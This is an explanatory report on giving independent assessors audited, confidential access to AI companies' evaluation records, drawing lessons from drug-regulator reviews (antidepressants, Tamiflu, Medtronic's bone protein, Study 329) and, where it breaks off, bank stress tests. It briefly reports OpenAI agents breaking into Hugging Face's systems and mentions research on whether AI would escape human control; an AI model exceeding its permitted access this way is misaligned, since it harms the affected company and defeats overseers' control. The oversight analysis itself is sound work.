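# Audited confidential access to AI companies' evaluation data for independent scientific assessment

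## What confidential access to AI evaluation data means

Confidential access to AI evaluation data is an arrangement in which an AI company lets outsiders examine unpublished records of its model tests on condition that they do not disclose them. These records are the evaluation data: the tasks, the transcripts of what the model did, the scores, the settings, the failed runs and the analyses that staff built on them. An assessor is a person or body outside the company who judges the data, or the company's claims about them, and reports a conclusion. Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind that conclusion, so how far they can rely on it depends on the terms of the access and on who checks the records.

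### What companies publish and what they keep

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and gives selected test scores. Coverage is uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) includes a count of topics across 100 model cards, an older and often shorter form of system card. Technical topics appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even when a company gives a safety score, it rarely gives the precise conditions of the test. Readers also cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

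AI companies mostly keep full transcripts, failed runs, internal benchmarks, usage data and staff surveys to themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, examined Anthropic's internal data for an assessment in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, almost none of which would appear in a system card. Anthropic provided measurements from two stages of training, figures for the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

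Some of the unpublished material strongly influences a company's own decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had scored so high on most of the company's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR (2026) found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted from its own earlier research that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such surveys. An outsider who knows only a survey's headline result can raise only the first of these objections, about sample size.

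Public and private wording can also differ. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The two versions do not contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would probably infer a lower number.

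### Why companies withhold records, and which reasons confidential access answers

Trade secrets are the reason companies give most readily for keeping evaluation data private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. Test records can reveal such information indirectly. For example, a chart of scores against training effort would show a rival which methods work. Confidential access addresses this concern fairly well, because companies mainly want to keep the information from competitors, and an assessor is not a competitor. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an assessor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

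Some evaluation records contain dangerous information. Transcripts of a biology test may discuss specific pathogens, and transcripts of attempts to break a safeguard amount to instructions for breaking it. Confidential access to these records works only if the assessor can store them as securely as the company does, since every extra copy can also leak.

Test questions pose a simpler problem. Once they are on the web, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because that data included the answers. A company can show its questions to a few assessors without spoiling them. Assessors face the same risk with their own private questions, because running them on a company's servers reveals them to the company.

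Personal data are harder to share because usage records contain customers' conversations, and those customers may not have agreed to let an outside researcher read them. The researcher's promise of secrecy does not replace their consent. The company has to obtain that consent, remove identities, or let the researcher run calculations that return only totals.

Companies also want to protect their reputations, though they seldom give this as a reason for restricting access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says that few companies are willing to let outside researchers test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products", and Charnock and colleagues list damage to reputation among the risks of wider access. Confidential access can address this concern only if the flaws also stay secret, in which case the public gains nothing from the assessment.

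### The two meanings of audit

Writers on AI, including Brundage and colleagues, often use "audit" to mean outside assessment as a whole. The word also covers two narrower checks within that assessment, one on the company and one on the outside assessor.

An audit of the data checks whether the records the assessor received are complete, accurate and unaltered. An assessor might recompute scores from a sample of transcripts, or count the test runs in the company's computing logs and compare the total with the number in the records it received. Assessors often get less assurance than such checks would provide. For its review of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to rely on. A formal statement of this kind, called an attestation, puts the company on record, so that hiding a problem it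 covers would mean making a false statement rather than just leaving something out, but the assessor still relies on the company's word.

An audit of the assessor checks whether the outsider used the confidential material only as agreed. Charnock and colleagues describe the usual tools: temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the role requires, and logs of who connected to a server, which files they opened and what they did. METR (2026) describes its own controls. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and a system checks logs from most of METR's platforms for unauthorised access. METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff and runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

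These controls have had some practical use. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, and treated both as near-misses.

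An audit can check how the assessor used the data or whether the company supplied all of it, and passing one check does not imply passing the other. A company can log every file an assessor opens and still have handed over only seven of ten evaluation runs. Access logs also make the assessor less independent if the company reads them, because it learns which lines of inquiry the assessor is following. A neutral party could hold the logs instead and release them only if a breach is suspected.

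### Access to the model and access to information about it

An assessor may be able to test a model freely and still know nothing about the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish access to the model from access to information about it, and they count the time allowed as a further dimension.

The paper grades access to the model by depth. With black-box access, the assessor sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each fragment of text, and lets the assessor train the model further on their own examples. With white-box access, the assessor can inspect and change the model's internal states. Access to information covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its safeguards, and its internal evaluations. The paper combines model access and information into three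 access levels.

| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | What the assessor learns of the company's own evaluations | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box testing, including versions without safety training | Assertions about internal runs, including conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box testing: further training, control over sampling, output probabilities | A detailed description of the methods behind reported results | At least 20 business days |
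| AL3 | White-box testing: full view of internal states | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves that word largely undefined. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, and noted that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been given only about a week. That October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees.

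For evaluation data, the third column of the table matters most. Under AL1 the assessor has the company's assertions, and can read the transcripts only under AL3. An assessor can also have access to a company's data but not to the relevant model. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*.

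There is some disagreement about whether more of one kind of access can make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues think that in general it cannot, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, however much the assessor has read about the model. Goyal and colleagues tested a related question in simulation by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of the auditor, how much of the target model it could see and how many queries it could send. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the internals. For catching a developer who had swapped in the model's response to a different input, the view of the internals was decisive. These results suggest that one kind of access can make up for another on some tasks. But "data" in these experiments means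 queries that the auditor sends to the model, and new queries cannot reveal what a company found in its own past tests. Goyal and colleagues leave documentation and logs to later work.

### Reproducibility, replicability and the lowest of ten runs

Reproducing an AI test score means applying the company's scoring program to its transcripts and getting the same number. Replicating the score means running the test again on the same model and getting a number close enough for chance to explain the difference. Replication therefore requires access to the version of the model that was tested, which the company may since have updated or withdrawn. In February 2025, Stanford HAI wrote that neither governments nor independent researchers could validate companies' internal safety testing, because companies did not release reproducible evaluations.

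A score can pass both checks and still mislead if the company chose it from several. Suppose a test has 100 hazardous tasks and the model has a 50% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. The standard error of a single run, which is the typical distance between its score and the true pass rate of 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Suppose the company runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, which is the most reassuring one on a test of dangerous abilities. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the mean. Here that is 7.7 points, so the company will report about 42% on average. If its safety policy required stronger safeguards at 45%, a single run would fall below that threshold about 14% of the time, and the lowest of ten would do so about 77% of the time.

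Suppose a company runs a test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, 42%. An assessor who rescored the published run would get the same 42%. One who ran the test again would get about 50%, but two runs typically differ by around 7 points, so the 8-point gap would look like chance. An assessor with access to all ten runs could average them and get 50%, with a standard error of only 1.6 points. Even an assessor who knew only that 42% was the lowest of ten scores could make a rough correction. These figures assume that the model has an independent, even chance of passing each task. If it always passes some tasks and always fails others, its scores vary less between runs, and the company gains less by choosing which one to publish.

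This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Staff throw out runs because of software faults, and they may look harder for a fault when the score surprises them. Medicine's main remedy is to register a trial before it begins, so that outsiders know which results should be reported. A company could do something similar for files by publishing a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that later shows whether anyone changed them.

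### Five questions for comparing the cases

Confidential access arrangements vary by field and by contract. The questions below cover the differences that affect how much a reader can trust the result.

1. Who chooses the assessor, and who pays? An assessor who depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic asks that its evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Money is only part of it, though: METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models, and an evaluator can hardly work without either. Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

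2. Can anyone compel the access? A company that grants access voluntarily can pick the moment, narrow the scope, or decline next time. Most access to AI companies' records rests on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Legal duties are narrow where they exist. California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and as Goyal and colleagues note, the Hugging Face breach fell outside the definition.

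3. How does the assessor check that the records are complete? The possible answers run from the company's word, through attestations and spot checks, to independent records made before anyone knew the results. Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence an audit can give in four assurance levels, and at present no auditor can reach the highest, which would rule out serious deception by the company.

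4. Can a second party re-run the analysis? If one team alone has seen the data, nobody else is in a position to find its mistakes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes the objection further. In her view there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a field cannot develop safety standards by relying on expert judgement that others are unable to inspect. A second assessor under the same confidentiality terms would meet part of this objection, since two teams could at least disagree.

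5. Who decides what the assessor may publish? Companies commonly reserve a right of redaction, the removal of material before publication, and the details vary. Anthropic could veto the whole of METR's October 2026 review of its risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though in the event it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to publish a redaction summary, a statement of whether the company had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. A reader who has such a summary knows that there is a gap in the evidence, whereas a veto can leave no trace that an assessment took place.

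## Drug trials: regulators and outside researchers who see company data

Drug companies, like AI companies, run most of the tests of their own products and keep the detailed records. But a company that wants to sell a new medicine must give those records to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The regulator studies them in confidence and then publishes some of its reasoning. Regulators' files cover trials that companies never published, so researchers have been able to measure how much is missing from the published record.

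### How the FDA reviews a trial

Before the first patient in a trial takes the drug, the company submits a protocol to the FDA. It states how many patients the company will recruit, which result will be the main one (the primary outcome) and how its statisticians will analyse that result. For most trials beyond the earliest phase, US law also requires an entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. The entry is much shorter than the protocol, which the FDA keeps confidential.

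When the trials are finished, the company applies for approval and submits a long report on each trial. It also submits electronic datasets that record, for each patient, whether they received the drug or the placebo, how they scored at each visit, whether they dropped out, and what side effects they had. FDA statisticians can use these data to recompute the main result, much as certifiers in economics re-run studies on restricted data. They also check whether the drug still beats the placebo under other reasonable assumptions, for example about the patients who dropped out.

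Researchers can reproduce a trial's results from a dataset that contains errors or made-up entries. FDA inspectors therefore audit trials by visiting some of the hospitals and clinics that ran them and comparing the submitted data with patients' original charts.

In difficult cases the FDA may call an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's reviewers in public and usually hold a nonbinding vote. McCaughan (2026) notes in *US FDA's Push For Greater Transparency* that these meetings allowed the FDA to be more open about its concerns while an application was still under review.

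After approving a drug, the FDA posts its medical and statistical reviews with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. Outsiders can follow the agency's reasoning and see the results of unpublished trials, but they normally cannot repeat the calculations because the patient-level data stay private.

The FDA long expected two convincing trials before it approved a drug, so the second trial replicated the first. In February 2026 the agency made a single well-controlled trial the default, according to BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026). Re-analysis and inspection now matter more, because there will often be no second trial to expose a mistake in the first.

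### The EMA's reliance on company reports

European reviewers have relied more on the company's own analysis. They mainly read summaries and trial reports, in a format that does not let them break down or reanalyse the results, according to CenterWatch's *EMA Gears Up for Raw Data Review Pilot Program*. The EMA has the legal power to ask a company for patient-level data at any time, according to Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*. But the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* reports that companies still send either summaries or individual records in PDF listings, which are hard to analyse.

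In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot in which companies could volunteer structured patient-level data with their applications. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value for the assessment. They reported that reviewers could answer some of their own questions instead of sending them to the company, and that the data helped most when a drug's balance of benefits and risks was contentious. 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. National regulators who were not leading a review also ran their own analyses and used them in their comments.

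This is fairly weak evidence that the data improved decisions. The companies had volunteered, the sample was tiny, and the survey measured opinions about usefulness rather than mistakes caught. The report is more convincing on the obstacles. European regulators had too few people skilled in statistical programming and biostatistics, and limited knowledge of the standard data formats. Without the ability to analyse the data, an agency gains little from a legal right to them. The European Commission has proposed that companies routinely submit patient-level data with new applications. For now, the EMA has extended the voluntary pilot until further notice.

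The EMA's publication policy goes further than the FDA's in one respect. Policy 0070, which the EMA's board adopted in October 2014, provides for publishing the clinical reports that companies submit, not only the regulator's own reviews. A second phase would cover patient-level data, but the EMA has never brought it into force. The agency suspended first-phase publication for everything except COVID-19 medicines, then resumed it for drugs with new active substances that its scientific committee had assessed from September 2023 onwards, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. It expanded publication further in 2025. That year it published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

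The EMA also received 732 requests for other documents in 2025, most from the pharmaceutical industry. The agency does not give the requesters' motives, but companies evidently find their rivals' files worth requesting, so worries about trade secrets have some basis.

### Rejection letters and the dispute over publishing them

Until recently, the FDA published its reasoning mainly for drugs it approved, so investors and patients usually had only the company's account of why the agency had rejected a drug. When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. Over the past decade it sent 157 of these letters for novel products and approved just under 56 novel drugs a year, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

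In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases covered 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, about 14%. Josh Morrison, head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes the study in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. AJMC reported that seven of the letters cited high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned the deaths. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined refusals at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to begin a review. Applicants disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them. The researchers in both studies worked for the FDA, and hardly anyone else could have made the comparison at the time because the letters were confidential.

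In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. All the letters concerned drugs that the agency later approved, and it had already published most of them in its approval files (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the agency added 89 previously unpublished letters and promised to release new ones promptly.

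The FDA has not kept this promise consistently. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking it to involve companies more and to redact all confidential information. The FDA stopped publishing complete response letters that month. Fierce Biotech reported that it resumed on 10 July with 14 letters, a few days after confirming the pause. In October the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) again committed the agency to openness about its decisions. By 12 November the agency appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu (2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

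One reason for the instability is that the FDA has traditionally presumed that even the existence of an application is confidential. It planned a rule to end that presumption, and in April its then commissioner, Marty Makary, asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents. The other reason is practical. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner who considered publishing the letters, later wrote that he decided against it because the agency lacked the staff to redact them, not because industry objected.

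The EMA makes companies justify each redaction they request for commercial reasons, then decides whether to allow it. In *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), the legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk recommends that the FDA do the same, with companies identifying the material by page and line. This gives companies much of the work but leaves the final decision to the regulator.

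Publishing the FDA's rejection letters may already have changed what companies disclose. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say companies are giving fuller accounts of rejections, now that readers may be able to compare those accounts with the letters. This is the analysts' impression, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2015 count.

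### What the FDA's files revealed about antidepressants

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues checked the medical literature against the FDA's reviews. They searched the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and found that 31% of the trials were unpublished.

Trials with positive results were much more likely to be published. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 that the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that in the researchers' opinion conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would therefore have seen 48 apparent successes (94%), whereas the FDA had judged 38 of the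 74 trials positive (51%).

Turner's group then used each source to calculate the drugs' standardised effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA data, so the published figure was 32% too high. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat the placebo in the full data, but by less than doctors had reason to believe. Turner's group could not establish whether the companies had failed to submit the papers or the journals had rejected them.

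Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Journals also accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That second result offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies had little reason to hide those results.

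Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine show how a different analysis of the same data can turn a negative result positive. Neither trial succeeded on its planned analysis, which replaced dropouts' missing scores with their last recorded ones. The published article pooled the two trials, used a different statistical method for the dropouts, and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analyses instead, the effect size was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so chance could easily explain it. The article reported the disappointing individual results only on the fifth page of its results section.

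Antidepressants are the best-documented case of reporting bias, but the review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical indications, involving about 50 treatments.

### Why registration matters

Turner's group could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of them. A company must send the agency its protocol before a trial begins, so it cannot later hide the trial or quietly change its primary outcome. An assessor with such a list knows which studies should exist and can ask for any that are missing. In the example of the AI company that runs a test ten times and publishes the lowest score, a register would list all ten runs, and the assessor would ask about the other nine.

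Public registers give outsiders some of the same protection. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress required companies to register many trials and to post basic results.

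Turner and colleagues listed registry numbers, where they could find them, for 30 trials of newer antidepressants. They found none for the six unpublished trials, but found numbers for all but two of the other 24. Registration may not have caused the difference, since the trials without numbers may simply have been older. But an outsider with only the public registers would probably have missed all six unpublished trials, five of which were unsuccessful trials of one drug, vilazodone. Vilazodone's effect size was 0.16 with those five trials included and 0.28 based on the journal articles alone.

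Registration also depends on enforcement. By 2022, US authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results uncollected, according to Turner and colleagues, and many journals that officially supported the rule were still publishing trials registered late or not at all. The FDA's own list is more reliable because the company needs the agency's permission to proceed.

### Tamiflu: access after a four-year dispute

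Researchers outside the regulator have to ask the company for trial data, and the best-known refusal concerned the influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). Governments had stockpiled it partly because a 2003 article that pooled ten trials reported fewer complications such as pneumonia. Most of those trials had never been published in full. In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence, asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the underlying data.

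Roche offered the reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from revealing even that the agreement existed. They declined because they could not have told readers what they had seen or on what terms. Roche then supplied only parts of its clinical study reports. These are internal accounts of a company's trials that can run to thousands of pages and include the protocol, the planned analyses and detailed tables of results and side effects. Roche agreed to release the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign led by the reviewers and the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers did not receive the patient-level datasets.

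*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is a review based on these reports and on regulators' comments. The researchers searched journals only for trials that the manufacturers had not run. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to about 6.3, caused more nausea and vomiting, and had no proven effect on hospital admissions. They also judged the trial evidence on pneumonia too unreliable to support the earlier claim. Roche stood by its data and rejected the review's overall conclusions. It objected to the statistical methods and to the exclusion of observational studies, in which researchers follow patients who received the drug in ordinary care.

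The full reports settled part of the argument. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people. Roche-sponsored investigators and the Cochrane group still disagreed about how it does so. They also could not settle whether it prevents deaths, because the trials had not tested it on enough severely ill patients, and full access to the company's data could not make up for that. Observational studies suggested that it does prevent them, but the patients who received the drug may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

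### Medtronic's bone-growth protein: the same data given to two teams

The device maker Medtronic sells a protein, rhBMP-2, that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae. By 2011, the FDA had warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used it in the neck, a critical review had reported far more complications than the original studies had, and the US Senate had opened an inquiry into Medtronic's influence on those studies. According to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*, Senate staff found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing articles by its physician consultants.

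In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to give all its trial data on the protein to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, and paid for the work through a grant to Yale. The project invited proposals and chose two teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* that each team received records of 2,091 individual patients from 17 trials, with the protocols, internal reports and adverse event reports. The teams worked on the same research questions without seeing each other's methods. They had no direct contact with Medtronic and sent any questions through a coordinator at Yale.

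A Medtronic representative could comment on the drafts as one of several reviewers but could not veto them. Both teams published in a medical journal in June 2013, and Yale later opened the data to other researchers on request. The teams registered their plans in February 2012, more than two months after the data arrived, and left out the detailed methods of analysis, so the public cannot rule out that the data influenced some of their choices.

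The table gives some results as relative risks, with 95% confidence intervals. A relative risk of 1 means no difference in risk between the protein and the comparison treatment.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25), all types of surgery together | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for surgery from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) from the back and side |
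| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The teams' conclusions on fusion differ more than their estimates do. York found no evidence that the protein's effect differed between types of surgery, so it pooled them all. This gave it enough patients for a clear result, and it concluded that the protein helps bones fuse. Oregon analysed each type separately. One of its estimates, 1.16, is almost the same as York's, but it is based on fewer patients and its interval includes 1, so Oregon reported no proven advantage. On cancer, both teams found an uncertain increase over 48 months. Oregon also reported a significant increase at 24 months and warned that the cancers were of very different kinds.

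Low and colleagues consider both approaches defensible. Their group included the project's organisers and a member of each team, so they had some stake in that judgement, but the published figures support it. If only one team had analysed the data, doctors would have seen either the benefit or the lack of proof and could have taken it for the only possible reading.

The two reviews did agree that the protein offered patients little clear advantage. York called the improvement in pain clinically insignificant, and Oregon found it hard to identify any patients for whom the protein was clearly the better choice. Oregon also compared the confidential files with the early journal articles and concluded that the articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms through selective reporting. Medtronic maintained that the protein was safe and effective for its approved uses.

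### Study 329: re-coding side effects from the original forms

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. Its sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The 2001 article on the trial presented the drug as safe and effective for this age group. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents from a lawsuit, reports that a writer from a medical communications company produced the drafts. GSK sent the article to doctors who were considering the drug for young patients.

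New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK settled and agreed to post its trial results online. Because of that agreement, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could later analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials, including the unpublished ones, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

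The posted results were not enough to check how the company had classified side effects, so researchers needed the case report forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's condition. GSK let an independent team read the forms through a remote system that did not allow printing or downloading. The work was slow, and the team examined the forms of about a third of the patients. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports the main discovery, which was that the original investigators had used labels such as "mood lability" for some events the new team considered suicidal behaviour. The re-analysis, published in 2015, concluded that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective or safe.

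GSK replied that it had helped the researchers by providing the data, and that their finding was consistent with a risk of suicidal behaviour that had been on the drug's label for more than a decade. The label did carry that warning, but GSK's reply does not address why the 2001 article had presented the drug as safe. The re-analysis is also limited, because deciding whether an ambiguous note describes suicidal behaviour takes judgement, and the researchers did not read most of the forms.

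A statistician with only the company's coded dataset would have reproduced its reassuring count exactly, because the disputed decisions came before the coding. AI evaluations have a comparable step, in which a person or another model classifies each transcript as showing dangerous behaviour or not. An assessor who receives only the scores cannot check those classifications.

Trials from this period still complicate later analyses. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to test how much historical trials with serious data-quality problems influenced their estimates in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*.

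### The five questions applied to medicine

| Case | Who chooses and pays? | Can anyone compel access? | How does the assessor check completeness? | Can a second party re-run the analysis? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The law assigns the review; company fees fund much of it | Yes, as a condition of approval | Protocols filed in advance; site inspections | The FDA re-runs the company's work; outsiders usually cannot re-run the FDA's | The FDA, within secrecy law |
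| EMA | The law assigns the review; company fees fund much of it | Yes, but it seldom asks for patient-level data | Trial registers; site inspections | Other national regulators can in the pilot | The EMA, after companies propose redactions |
| Tamiflu | The reviewers chose the topic; public money | No | Registers, regulators' files and letters to manufacturers | Others can read the reports but lack patient-level data | The reviewers |
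| Bone-growth protein | Yale chose the teams; Medtronic paid | No | Medtronic's transfer, plus the teams' own searches | Yes, two teams did, and others may apply | The teams, after comments from Medtronic |
| Study 329 | The researchers chose the trial; GSK did not pay | Only for posted results, after a lawsuit | Original forms for about a third of patients | Others would need GSK's permission to see the forms | The researchers |

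Companies provide funding in three of the five cases, including to both regulators. Regulators are protected because a company can neither choose a different regulator nor withhold the fee if it dislikes the result. Industry still has some influence over the FDA as a whole, because Congress has to renew the agency's fee law periodically, next by September 2027, and companies take part in the negotiations. Yale provided a more limited form of the same protection by acting as an intermediary between Medtronic and the teams Medtronic was paying for.

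### Where the comparison with AI fails

A tablet on sale today has the same composition as the tablet in the trial, so the results of a ten-year-old trial still apply to it. An AI company, however, may change a model's training, instructions or safeguards within weeks. An assessor who spent four years obtaining the records, as the Tamiflu reviewers did, would be assessing a model that nobody uses any more. Any register of AI tests would have to identify the exact version and settings of the model in each run.

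Drug trials also have relatively settled endpoints. Psychiatrists have used the same depression scales for decades, and the FDA will say in advance which results it accepts as evidence of benefit. Cotra objects that AI safety lacks settled methods of measurement. Registering a test in advance prevents a company from switching to a more flattering measure later, but it doesn't ensure that the original measure is good. The York and Oregon teams reached different verdicts even with agreed outcomes and identical data, and two teams assessing an AI company's records would probably disagree more.

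Another problem is that AI companies run far more tests than drug companies do. A large drug trial takes years and costs millions of dollars, so companies run few of them and a regulator can keep track of each. Engineers may run an AI evaluation hundreds of times in a week, often just to see whether the software works. Requiring a protocol for every run would give the assessor too many entries to review, but if exploratory runs were exempt, companies could call a disappointing run exploratory. A more workable rule might require companies to register in advance only the tests that inform a release decision and to log all other runs automatically.

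AI assessors also have an advantage over drug researchers because their tests are cheap to repeat. Repeating Study 329 with 275 new adolescents just to check the first result would be unethical and too expensive, so researchers had to reconstruct it from old forms. An assessor with access to the right version of a model can rerun the test in hours and compare the results with the company's records.

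The largest difference between drug companies and AI companies is that drug companies have a legal duty to submit their trial data. The FDA sees unfavourable trials because a company that withholds them risks losing the right to sell its drug. AI companies can generally release a model without a regulator's approval, even where they have narrower reporting duties. Assessors of AI companies are more like the Cochrane reviewers in 2009, who could refuse unacceptable terms but then had to do without the data.

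## Bank stress tests: confidential loan data and published results

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, collects confidential records from the largest banks and does the whole analysis itself, whereas the FDA mainly checks a company's analysis of its own trials. Each year the Fed estimates how much each of these banks would lose in a severe recession and publishes the estimates under the banks' names. These estimates affect how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

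Outsiders never see the loan data behind these results. The Fed did not publish its full models until October 2025, after years of argument about whether an assessor should keep its methods secret from the companies it assesses.

### From loan files to a capital requirement

The test begins with the same scenario for every bank, in which the Fed specifies the paths of 28 economic variables. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices, and some must assume the bankruptcy of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most.

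The Fed then applies the scenario to data that banks file on a set of confidential forms, the FR Y-14. Every month banks report on individual mortgages and credit card accounts. Every quarter they report each of their larger corporate loans, along with securities and trading positions. A third, annual form contains the bank's own projections.

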